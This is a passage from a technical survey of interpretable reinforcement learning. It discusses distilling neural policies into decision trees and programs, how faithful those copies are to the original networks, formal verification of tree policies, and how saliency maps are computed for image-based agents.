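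Researchers extract such a machine from a recurrent network by sorting the network's continuous memory values and its observations, separately, into a limited number of classes and recording which class follows which as the agent plays. Koul, Fern and Greydanus took this approach in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2019), and Danesh and colleagues returned to it in 2021. The sorting discards detail, and the resulting states are only numbered, so a reader who learns that the agent moves up in state 3 still has to watch the game to find out what state 3 stands for.

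### INTERPRETER: a tree that becomes Python code

INTERPRETER, a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues, keeps the hard tests of an ordinary tree but lets each test compare two features. Trees whose tests combine features are called *oblique trees* because their boundaries can run diagonally through the space of states. INTERPRETER allows only the simplest combination, one feature minus another.

The method first masks idle features, which never change during play, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong or the ladders in Kangaroo. This loses nothing, since the tree can absorb a constant into its thresholds. The method then computes the difference between every pair of remaining features and gives CART both the original features and the differences. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so masking reduces it sharply. The submarine game Seaquest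 has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs, but masking leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without masking, the program ran out of memory on the larger games.

INTERPRETER trains decision trees to imitate the policy, using DAgger or Q-DAgger for ten rounds of 10,000 steps and limiting the number of leaves. It keeps the tree with the best return and converts it to Python. Each test becomes an if-else statement and each leaf becomes a return statement, and a final pass merges redundant branches. The conversion involves no learning, and the whole extraction takes a few minutes.

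The trees, limited to 64 nodes and therefore 31 tests, matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues call the scores on the other two comparable, but also report that no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher on Tennis. Sixteen nodes were enough to beat the teacher on Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders. Trees without the difference features scored far below the teachers on Atari, even with many more tests.

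On simulated robots, the trees matched their teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, where larger trees still fell short. A likely reason is that Walker2d and Hopper must stay upright and an episode ends when they fall, whereas the other two robots can recover from a clumsy movement. Each leaf also outputs fixed joint commands, which may be too coarse for balancing.

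The program for Pong is short enough to print. This version condenses and slightly rearranges the code, and replaces the game's action names with "up", "down" and "stay":

```
if player.y - ball.y <= -0.59:
    if ball.x <= -0.61:                  return "up"
    elif player.y - ball.y <= -0.81:     return "down"
    else:                                return "stay"
elif ball.x <= 0.05:
    if enemy.y <= 0.25:                  return "down"
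    else:                                return "up"
elif player.y - ball.y > -0.43 and ball.x - ball.y > -0.20:
    return "up"
else:                                    return "stay"
```

Heights are measured down from the top of the screen, so a clearly negative value of `player.y - ball.y` means that the paddle is above the ball. The positions are rescaled, so the thresholds are not in pixels. Roughly, if the paddle is well above the ball, the program moves it up when the ball is at the opponent's end. Otherwise, it moves the paddle down if the gap is very large and keeps it still if not. If the paddle is not well above the ball, the move depends on which half the ball is in. When the ball is in the opponent's half, the program moves the paddle down, unless the opponent's paddle is low, in which case it moves the agent's paddle up. When the ball is in the agent's half, the program moves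 the paddle up if the paddle is level with the ball or below it and the ball is far enough to the right for its height. Otherwise, it keeps the paddle still.

This program scores 15.5 out of a possible 21. Anyone can follow it by hand, so its simulatability is excellent, but some of its rules are harder to explain. The second line moves the paddle further away from a ball that is below it. This may be sensible preparation for the return shot or an accident of the training data, and the code doesn't show which. One of the six tests depends on the opponent's paddle. Kohler and colleagues treat this dependence as a flaw and correct it by hand.

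They argue that differences between features stay easy to understand, because a difference is a distance along one axis. This is true of `player.y - ball.y` but not of `ball.x - ball.y`, which subtracts a height from a horizontal position. The Seaquest program tests the player's previous horizontal position minus a submarine's previous height. CART picks whichever difference best separates the actions, even if it means nothing to a reader.

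An experiment on maize farming shows the same point more clearly, because the true policy is known. The teacher was a human expert's rule for fertilising a simulated crop, which applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER's program chose the same amounts as the expert's rule, and an agronomist approved of the features it relied on. But its first test subtracts the days since planting from a nitrogen figure, and others subtract grain weight or biomass from it. A reader could check every line of the program without realising that the original rule only applies fixed amounts on three set days.

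### Who turns the pixels into objects?

The code above contains `ball.x` and `enemy.y` because Kohler and colleagues supplied them using OCAtari, a tool that reads the positions of a game's objects from the simulated console's memory (RAM). They say they use it to save computation and because object detection is not the subject of their work.

Most readable students for Atari games depend on such an object-centric state, so they don't explain how the objects are found. If the teacher plays from pixels, as VIPER's teacher did in Pong, much of its network locates the ball and the paddles, and the student's code omits this step. If the network sometimes mistook a speck for the ball, the code would not show it. If the teacher also receives the object list, teacher and student have the same inputs, but the teacher is no longer an agent that learned to play from images.

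The list also limits what a student can express. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list omits the oxygen bar in Seaquest, no rule can depend on oxygen. In Ms. Pac-Man, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background, although an agent can't navigate without them. If a network uses something missing from the list, the tree has to imitate the resulting behaviour using listed features that happen to vary with the missing one, and the code will then show the behaviour as depending on the wrong object.

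Outside a simulator there is usually no memory to read, so some researchers use neural networks to detect objects in images. This makes the method more widely applicable, but the readable program then takes its input from a network that people can't read.

### Formulas for continuous actions

A leaf that holds one fixed command is a poor fit for robots and vehicles. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a linear formula in each leaf and lets each test combine any number of continuous features with any weights.

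ORCAID runs the teacher, groups the visited states into clusters, and samples new states around the cluster centres so that states the agent visits often do not dominate the data. The teacher then labels these samples. To split a group of states, the method tries many random dividing planes, fits separate linear formulas on the two sides of each, and keeps the plane with the smallest squared error. If that error is still too large, a further search adjusts the plane. ORCAID then drops features that barely affect the fit, merges neighbouring regions that one formula can fit, and repeats the process in a DAgger loop.

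For Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the network:

- If any of three linear conditions on position and velocity holds, the force is 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, the force is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

Here x is the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over that range, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the rules push the car right in one set of states and left in the rest, with varying force. Most of the strategy is in the three conditions that decide when to switch between the formulas, and these conditions are harder to read than the formulas themselves.

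On eight of nine control tasks, ORCAID's students kept at least as much of the teacher's return as three rival types of readable model. On the ninth, HalfCheetah, a rule learner called Cubist did slightly better. ORCAID's models were smaller than Cubist's on every task, and smaller than ordinary trees on every task except HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the largest task, ORCAID took 30 minutes to fit, compared with 15 seconds for a tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured readability by counting parameters and by asking six language models to grade the explanations. They left a study with people for later.

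A student can also be a model without branches, such as the explainable boosting machine that Bruninx and colleagues fitted to their wind farm controller. Its first version explained 61% of the variation in the teacher's actions, compared with 45% for a three-level tree. Even a large ensemble of trees, too complicated to read, reached only 72%, so the teacher was difficult for any student to copy. The two readable students differed less in savings than in fit, with the tree cutting imbalance costs by about 77% and the boosting machine by 89%.

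### Why copy a network at all?

All these methods try to make a small model act like a large one. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can be the wrong goal, because a small tree that imitates a policy too complicated for it can waste its few leaves, as VIPER's did on Frozen Lake. The paper concludes that it is better to optimise the tree directly for return.

The obstacle is that a tree has no gradient, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing but sometimes sends a state to a different leaf. DTPO, the method in Vos and Verwer's 2024 paper, applies the gradient to the tree's outputs instead of its structure. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and runs this policy for 10,000 steps. It then uses a neural network's estimates of state values to calculate the advantage of each action taken. For each recorded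 state, it calculates slightly better action probabilities, and it fits a new tree to them.

Suppose there are two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the agent moved up with an advantage of 1. With a step size of 1, the gradient for this record adds 0.5 to the logit for "up" and subtracts 0.5 from the other, which raises the target probability for "up" to 0.73. DTPO then fits the next tree to predict 0.73 in states like this one. It keeps the new tree if the objective improves, repeats the procedure 1,500 times, and returns the best tree after rounding each leaf to its most probable action. The finished policy doesn't use the value network.

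Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 problems, with at most 16 leaves per tree. DTPO had the higher average return on seven and VIPER on ten. Five of the problems show why the results differ:

| Problem | DQN teacher | VIPER's copy of it | DTPO, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
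| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Pendulum | −153.76 | −207.49 | −628.49 |

In the first two rows, VIPER fails because its teacher failed. Those results are a reason to find a better teacher, but they don't show whether copying is a mistake. The noughts and crosses result is much better evidence for Xiong and colleagues' argument, because the teacher was nearly perfect and the tree trained without it still beat the copy by a wide margin.

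On Frozen Lake, by contrast, VIPER's 16-leaf copy almost equalled its teacher, and DTPO did badly. Vos and Verwer had shown in 2023 that a directly optimised three-level tree, with at most eight leaves, could beat VIPER's on the same grid. A neural network trained with PPO, the method on which DTPO is based, scored only 0.01 there, so the difficulty lay in the learning method and not in the tree. A better small policy may exist even if direct optimisation cannot find it.

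SPOT avoids this kind of learning failure by requiring a complete mathematical description of the problem. It alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current tree and searching for the tree whose actions look best according to those values. The search gives more weight to states that the current tree visits often, and it discards a group of trees once it can prove that the best tree is not among them.

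Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT, the earlier exact method, on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states. They gave each method an hour to find a three-level tree. SPOT did better on five problems and worse on four. On one of the four, a model of the FireWire connection protocol, SPOT scored −0.01 and OMDT scored 0.05, but SPOT reached 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. They also prove that SPOT converges to the optimum if some tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy. The proof does not cover problems where no such tree exists, which are the ones their argument against imitation is about.

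Like OMDT's trees, those from DTPO and SPOT can replace a network but can't explain an existing one, because only a copy can provide evidence about the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues got such evidence by distilling rules from a network, reflecting them to apply to the mirror-image situation, and letting them override the network there. On the Swimmer robot, 61% of these trials raised the return, by up to 4.2%. The network evidently handled some situations worse than their mirror images, which a tree trained without reference to it could not have revealed.

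Many distillation methods fall between the two approaches. VIPER and INTERPRETER train several students to imitate the teacher, then keep the one with the highest return. Verma and colleagues say that their search uses the teacher only as a guide to a high-reward program and does not aim to match it perfectly. These methods would choose a candidate that plays better than the teacher over one that imitates it more closely, which is the wrong choice for anyone trying to understand the teacher network.

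## Does the copy behave like the original network?

Keeping the student with the highest return is a sensible way to find a good player, but it doesn't establish that the student behaves like its teacher. Researchers compare the two policies in four main ways:

- Agreement compares their choices in the same states.
- For continuous actions such as forces, exact matches are rare, so researchers measure the error instead, usually as the mean squared difference between the two actions.
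- The difference in return compares the rewards that the policies collect when each plays on its own.
- The similarity of visited states compares the situations that each policy gets into when it plays on its own.

A student can do well on one measure and badly on another. Bewley (2020) complains in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* that researchers often train a student for one measure and evaluate it by another, without first deciding what the student is for.

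### Agreement in which states?

How often the student agrees with its teacher depends on which states the researcher tests. A student can drift away from the states its teacher usually visits, so it may agree with the teacher on 99% of those states but far less often on the ones it reaches itself. Bewley considers the teacher's states the obvious default for explaining the teacher, though someone with a narrower question, such as how a network drives after a skid, should test the states relevant to that question.

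A grid of evenly spaced test states can include many that the agent rarely reaches. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) tested trees on such a grid for cart-pole. It included cart positions up to 2.4 units from the centre, although every episode starts within 0.05 units of it and a competent policy may never go far. For their soft trees, agreement on the grid had no obvious relationship to return, and they suggest that many of the tested states rarely come up in play.

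Two policies with high agreement can still diverge. If disagreements are independent and agreement is 95% per step, the chance that 100 consecutive actions all match is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real disagreements tend to cluster. If they all fell in a fifth of the episodes, the policies would match perfectly in the other four fifths, and average agreement would still be 95%. Knowing where the policies disagree is therefore useful, as well as how often.

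*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Farooq and Iqbal, compares decision trees with the networks they were distilled from. The networks control five simulated drones that send each other messages as they search for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. The trees, with about 1,800 tests each, matched the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out records. Agreement was only 78.2% when the trees used the drones' 14 raw observations instead of 50 hand-designed features.

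Of the disagreements, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and 7% when another drone was within two cells. Farooq and Iqbal take the 7% as a sign that the trees are reliable where drones risk colliding. But if such states make up 7% of all states, the trees are no more accurate there than elsewhere.

High agreement doesn't guarantee competent play either. Bewley describes an earlier experiment in which trees imitated driving policies. The largest trees were at least 99.9% accurate on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

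### Equal returns, different behaviour

Suppose an agent has to walk around a pillar to reach a goal, and the left and right routes are equally long. If the teacher always goes right and the student always goes left, they get identical returns even though they choose different actions at the first step.

An identity that Garrido-Merchán uses shows when this can happen. For a teacher that always takes its most probable action,

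teacher's return − student's return = average of Aₛ(s, teacher's action) / (1 − γ)

The average covers the states the teacher visits, with later visits discounted. Aₛ is the advantage of the teacher's action when the student chooses every action afterwards. It is 0 wherever the two policies agree, so the whole gap comes from disagreements. But disagreements can add up to 0, either because the two actions are equally good, as at the pillar, or because the student's improvements offset its mistakes. For example, a student that loses 0.5 in 2% of the visits and gains 1.0 in another 1% has the same return as its teacher, even though they disagree in 3% of the visits.

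Scores are more reliable evidence that a student differs from its teacher than that it matches. Two identical policies playing the same game have the same expected return, so a student that reliably outscores its teacher, like Ringer and Tokic's spacecraft-landing tree, cannot be an exact copy.

Garrido-Merchán produces such students on purpose by distilling a network into a list of rules, then running a program that edits the rules and keeps only the edits that raise the return. With teachers whose training had stopped early, the edited rules outscored the teacher in all 15 runs. Some of these gains can come from states the teacher rarely visits, where changes hardly affect an agreement score that weights states by how often the teacher visits them.

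Comparing returns from many starting points is stricter than comparing one average. Dahlin and colleagues started the teacher and each student from 400 states of Mountain Car and calculated the typical difference between their returns. This difference changed little with tree depth, whereas ordinary trees agreed with the teacher steadily more as depth increased. Agreement was the better predictor of how well a tree played.

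### A smooth teacher and a jerky student

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) gives a physical example of equal returns. The teacher balances a pole on a cart and can apply any force between −3 and 3. The student is a tree with at most seven levels, so it can apply at most 128 different forces. Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the teacher's actions while collecting data, to show the tree how to recover from near-falls.

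The teacher got the maximum return of 1,000 in every evaluation episode, and the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. But the teacher holds the pole almost still with small, smooth forces, while the tree switches abruptly between pushing left and right, so the pole swings back and forth between two angles. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could wear out real machinery. The return doesn't reflect the difference because the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, however it moves.

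The paper gives the swing as about 0.5 radians to either side, which must be a mistake, because an episode ends if the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians. It also calls the bounded swing mathematical proof of stability, but 50 successful simulations are only evidence of it.

An average error can also hide this kind of difference. If the teacher applies no force and the student alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, the mean squared error is only 0.09 on a scale six units wide, but the student's motor reverses at every step. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore also look at how often the force changes direction and how far the pole tilts from vertical.

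Comparing the visited states would expose the swinging pole as well. *DCUR*, a study of how neural students learn from a teacher's data, has a simple way of doing this. *DCUR* (2021) trains a classifier to guess whether a state came from the teacher's play or the student's, and defines

overlap = 2 × (1 − the classifier's accuracy)

If the classifier can only guess, its accuracy is 50% and the overlap is 1. If it is always right, the overlap is 0.

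This measure ignores actions, so Bewley discusses a fuller version that compares how often each pair of state and action occurs. Only one policy can produce a given distribution of pairs, so a perfect match would mean the policies were the same. A small tree will rarely match perfectly, and Bewley notes that a closer match does not steadily improve either agreement or return.

### A power-grid tree that outscores its teacher

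*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) illustrates all of these issues. Its PPO teacher keeps a simulated electricity grid running by changing how lines and substations connect, with 219 actions to choose from. Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled the teacher into a single tree with 100 leaves and, separately, into a forest, a large set of trees that decide jointly. The tree had 199 nodes and the forest had 190,628.

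The tree chose the teacher's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and the forest did so in only 63.3%. The tree's action was among the teacher's top three in 99.9% of states, but this is a weak test because two actions dominate the teacher's choices. In the top levels of the tree, a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always outputs the same action. The 78.3% should be compared with the score of a student that always picks this action, which might also agree with the teacher quite often.

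Dmitruka and Freivalds then ran each policy on 100 held-out episodes of up to three simulated weeks:

| Policy | Top-action agreement | Mean reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The two students differ by 15 percentage points in agreement but earn nearly the same reward. Both clearly outperform the teacher, so neither is an exact copy.

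Part of the improvement may come from removing randomness. The teacher samples its actions from its probabilities, so it sometimes picks a poor one, while the students always take the same action in the same state. The comparison doesn't include a run in which the teacher always takes its most probable action, which would show how much this matters. Removing randomness can raise or lower a teacher's return because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, the most probable action is not always the most valuable one.

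The tree also seems to rely on different inputs than the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each policy depends on each input by shuffling that input's values. The teacher depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree on which parts of the grid were connected to each other. The two kinds of input are probably correlated, which makes such measurements less certain. Still, an engineer who read the tree to find out why the teacher had acted would probably get the wrong reason.

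The dependence on connections could also cause problems in new situations, because the same connections can occur under very different loads. The training data came only from moments when some line was above 85% of its limit. Agreement on these test states is no evidence of how the tree behaves in calm periods or under unfamiliar kinds of stress. The tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one held-out episode that it completed.

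### When the teacher disagrees with itself

The forest's low agreement is surprising because a forest can represent far more complicated policies than the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the labels caused it. For each state, they recorded three actions drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels.

Suppose the teacher gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In about 24% of such states, one of the two less likely actions will get at least two of the three labels. A model flexible enough to fit each state separately will learn the wrong action there. A small tree pools many similar states in each leaf, which averages out much of the noise. Labelling every state with the teacher's most probable action, or training on the probabilities themselves, would avoid the problem.

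Randomness in the teacher's choices also lowers the student's measured accuracy. In this example, even a perfect student that always picks the most probable action will match a randomly drawn label only 60% of the time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which distils a language-model agent, adjusts for this by running the teacher again on the same information, measuring how often it repeats its recorded action, and dividing the student's accuracy by that rate. Here the teacher would repeat itself with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so a student that matched 46% of the labels would do as well as a second run of the teacher.

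### What a proof about a tree covers

Testing can only sample a policy's behaviour, while formal verification covers every state in a specified set. Verification is much easier for decision trees than for neural networks, which was the main reason Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* uses a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the paddle moves along the bottom of the screen. The state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. A neural network teacher averaged the maximum score of 250 over 50 games. VIPER distilled it into a decision tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly.

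To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If so, the same argument applies from the new position, and the game never ends. The toy game's physics is linear apart from the bounces, and the tree consists of threshold tests, so the claim can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, was used to search for a game that violates the claim.

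The Z3 solver found a starting state from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. This failure had not appeared in the tree's 50 perfect games, and the neural teacher did not lose from the same state.

Bastani and colleagues found two ways to fix the problem. They could add a test at the top of the tree to select a safer action in the troublesome region, or make the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game but not the policy. After each fix, Z3 proved that no losing game remained. Every check took less than five seconds.

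The proof applies to the repaired tree in this idealised game. There is no such proof for the network, and Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it has losing states. They could not attempt the same proof for Atari Pong because they had no equations for how that game behaves.

For Atari Pong, they checked *robustness* instead, meaning how far the numbers describing a state can change before the policy picks a different action. Checking the 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. For a neural network, they used Reluplex, a network verification tool, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Its answers were also less precise.

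In this comparison, Bastani and colleagues used a separate network, trained on the same seven numbers as the tree, rather than the tree's teacher. The timings are good evidence that trees are faster to check than networks, but they provide no evidence about the teacher's robustness.

Verification also depends on choosing the right property. On cart-pole, both the network and the tree had a perfect return, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position. The reward only requires the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues had to distil a different teacher, a conventional controller designed for stability, to get a tree they could prove stable.

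### When could the proof carry over to the network?

A proof about the student holds for the teacher if the two choose the same action in every state the proof covers. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) achieves this by converting the network's weights directly into a tree instead of training a tree on examples.

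The method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Once we know which units output 0, the rest of the network is a linear formula. The tree therefore first tests whether each unit's input is positive, and then which action's output is largest. In one example, a network with a single hidden unit becomes a tree with three leaves, and its whole policy is "action 3 if the second input exceeds 0.001, otherwise action 1". The algorithm skips combinations of unit states that can never occur.

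Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network give the same output for every possible input, so an engineer can verify the tree and deploy the network. Verification with the tree was up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole.

The drawback is that the upper limit on the size of the tree grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These tasks have two and four inputs, while the DQN for Pong takes in 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values. Each test in the tree can also combine all of the inputs, so an exact copy may be no easier for a person to read than the network, although it is useful to a solver.

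With an approximate copy, one could try to limit how much harm the disagreements can do. Farooq and Iqbal calculated that their trees have a 0.3% chance of a collision per episode, below their limit of 1%. If the tree and network disagree in a fraction ε of states and an episode has H steps, they show that

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a risk below 1%, agreement would have to exceed 99.996%.

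They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and observed collisions in 0.2% of them. Other results transferred less well. Drones controlled by the networks captured all three targets in 48.2% of episodes, compared with a calculated 43.8% for the trees. The simulations are reassuring, but they test the networks directly, which someone could do without distilling anything, and they cover only the starting positions that the researchers sampled. Even the 0.3% figure for the trees is not a strict guarantee, because the calculation uses estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

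Bewley criticises Bastani and colleagues for analysing a tree to prove properties of the network. This seems unfair, because their paper sets out to produce a verified tree that can replace the network. But the criticism does apply to anyone who cites such a proof as evidence that the network is safe.

### Training for agreement

If the student is meant to explain the teacher, it makes sense to train it to agree with the teacher. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's weighting favours reward over agreement because it concentrates on states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward and gives little weight to the rest.

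Their method, FIPE, scores a student by its return minus a penalty:

score = return − η × (teacher's probability for the action − student's probability)²

A larger η gives more weight to agreement. After each round of imitation, FIPE keeps the new student only if it scores better than the old one. It also keeps a ranked list of up to ten students and retests them in small batches to avoid choosing one that scored well by luck.

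Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, repeating the training ten times for each method. These are the averages for battles of three against three and eight against eight:

| Student | Agreement, 3 v 3 | Wins, 3 v 3 | Agreement, 8 v 8 | Wins, 8 v 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree from DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree from VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
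| Tree from FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Support vector machine from FIPE | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree matched the teacher's actions far more often than the other trees did and also won more. In the larger one, its agreement with the teacher was only 2.4 points higher than DAgger's. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because FIPE also uses a different method to select among its students. Unweighted DAgger already trains its trees to match the teacher's actions, so the selection method could account for some of the gain.

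The last two columns show that agreement can be a poor guide to performance. Three of the students agree with the teacher about 77% of the time, but one almost never wins, another wins about a quarter of its battles, and the third wins more than three quarters. The most successful of the three is a support vector machine, which separates actions with boundaries in the space of states and is harder to read than a small tree. Liu and colleagues conclude that trees perform poorly with so many inputs, and that their students cannot yet fully replace the networks.

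### Does a replacement need to be faithful?

There is a good argument for allowing a student to differ from its teacher. Bewley, building on a 2004 argument by Zhou about extracting rules from neural networks, distinguishes between replacing a network and interpreting it. If the student will replace the network, only the student's own performance matters, and copying the network's mistakes would make it worse. The network is needed only to train the student and can then be discarded.

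The power-grid tree succeeds by this standard because it keeps the grid running longer than the network does and an engineer can read its rules. Its disagreements with the network are no reason to reject it, but it needs its own safety tests because the network's record is not evidence about a different policy. Dmitruka and Freivalds accept this and call the tree a candidate controller, to be used only with independent limits on its actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar states.

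If the network will keep controlling the agent, Bewley thinks researchers should use the student to study the network's behaviour, and not judge the student by how well it plays. Bewley calls a student that performs better than the network in new situations "an actively bad result", because its success may hide the situations in which the network fails.

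## How is a saliency map computed for an agent that sees images?

A saliency map is computed from the agent's own network, not from a student whose behaviour could differ from it. Every method scores the parts of one image for one output of the network, such as a logit or the state value. Here, I is the image, I_p is the brightness of pixel p, f(I) is the chosen output and S(p) is the pixel's score.

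The scores can come from four sources:

- the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel
- a rule that divides the output among the pixels, layer by layer
- the change in the output when part of the image changes
- the weights of an "attention" layer built into the agent

These methods date from 2013 to 2019, and most began as tools for image classifiers.

### Gradients

The simplest score is a derivative:

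S(p) = |∂f(I) / ∂I_p|

The derivative of an output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each pixel, and a saliency map uses one row. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, produces that row in one backward pass through the network. For a DQN, the row contains 28,224 scores, one for each pixel of the four stacked frames.

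Wang and colleagues brought this method to reinforcement learning. Their "dueling" network estimates the state value and the advantages in separate branches, so they could make two maps of each frame:

S_V(p) = |∂V(s) / ∂I_p| and S_A(p) = |∂A(s, a*) / ∂I_p|

Here a* is the action with the largest advantage. In Enduro, the value map highlights the score display and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map is nearly dark when the road ahead is empty, and highlights a car directly in front. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) computed maps of this kind for an ordinary DQN and laid them over the game frames.

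A derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, so the map can miss an object that affects the score. Suppose the score for "up" is twice the ball's brightness, but never more than 1. When the ball is at full brightness, dimming it slightly has no effect, so the derivative is 0 and the ball is dark on the map, even though removing the ball would lower the score from 1 to 0.

A gradient is also computed as if each pixel could vary independently, but the pixels in a game's frames change together. A frame of Pong depends on a few numbers, such as the positions of the ball and paddles. When the ball moves, a few pixels darken while a few others brighten. Changing the image in the direction of the gradient instead adjusts thousands of pixels by unrelated amounts, and usually produces a speckled picture that the game could never show. Greydanus and colleagues give this as the reason gradient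 maps are hard to interpret.

Suppose, for example, that two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the same brightness in every frame the game can produce. A network that computes x₁ + x₂ and one that computes 5x₁ − 3x₂ then give identical outputs on all of these frames, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (5, −3). Training on these frames gives no reason to prefer either network, so part of a gradient map may be an accident of training that never affects play.

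SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the image:

S(p) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(I + noiseₙ) / ∂I_p

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over 20 copies of each frame, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added. Averaging makes the map cleaner, but the noisy frames are no more realistic than speckled ones.

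### Grad-CAM: gradients at a coarser level

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Image networks begin with convolutional layers, each of which produces a stack of small grids called channels. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as a bright vertical edge, and each cell of its grid corresponds to a region of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much each channel in the last convolutional layer matters to the chosen action, then finds where those channels are active.

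Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to the policy output of an actor-critic agent. The weight of channel k for action a is

α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂hᵃ / ∂Fᵏᵢⱼ

where hᵃ is the logit for action a, Fᵏᵢⱼ is the value of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. The map is then

S(i, j) = ELU(Σₖ α_k Fᵏᵢⱼ)

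Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 has a weighted sum of 0.8. A cell where they are 0 and 3 has a sum of −0.6, which is evidence against the action. The original Grad-CAM sets negative sums to 0 with a ReLU, and *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, a 2018 paper on policy networks, does the same. Weitkamp and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns −0.6 into about −0.45, to avoid the known problem of ReLUs getting stuck at 0.

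The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the frame, which makes the map look more detailed than it is. In the Atari network of Greydanus and colleagues, for example, an 80 by 80 frame passes through four convolutional layers that each halve its width and height, so the last grid has only 5 by 5 cells. Each cell depends on a window of up to 31 by 31 pixels. A bright cell can therefore show roughly where on the screen the important pattern is, but not whether it is the ball or a paddle close by.

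### Passing relevance back through the layers

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method, known as LRP, that divides up the output itself instead of measuring how it varies. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used it on Atari agents. The aim is to give each pixel a relevance R_p such that the relevances add up to the output:

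Σ_p R_p = f(I)

The procedure starts at the output, whose relevance is f(I), and works backwards. Each unit j shares its relevance R_j among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the activation of i multiplied by the connecting weight. The sum over k covers all the units that feed into j. Computing a complete map requires only one forward pass and one backward pass.

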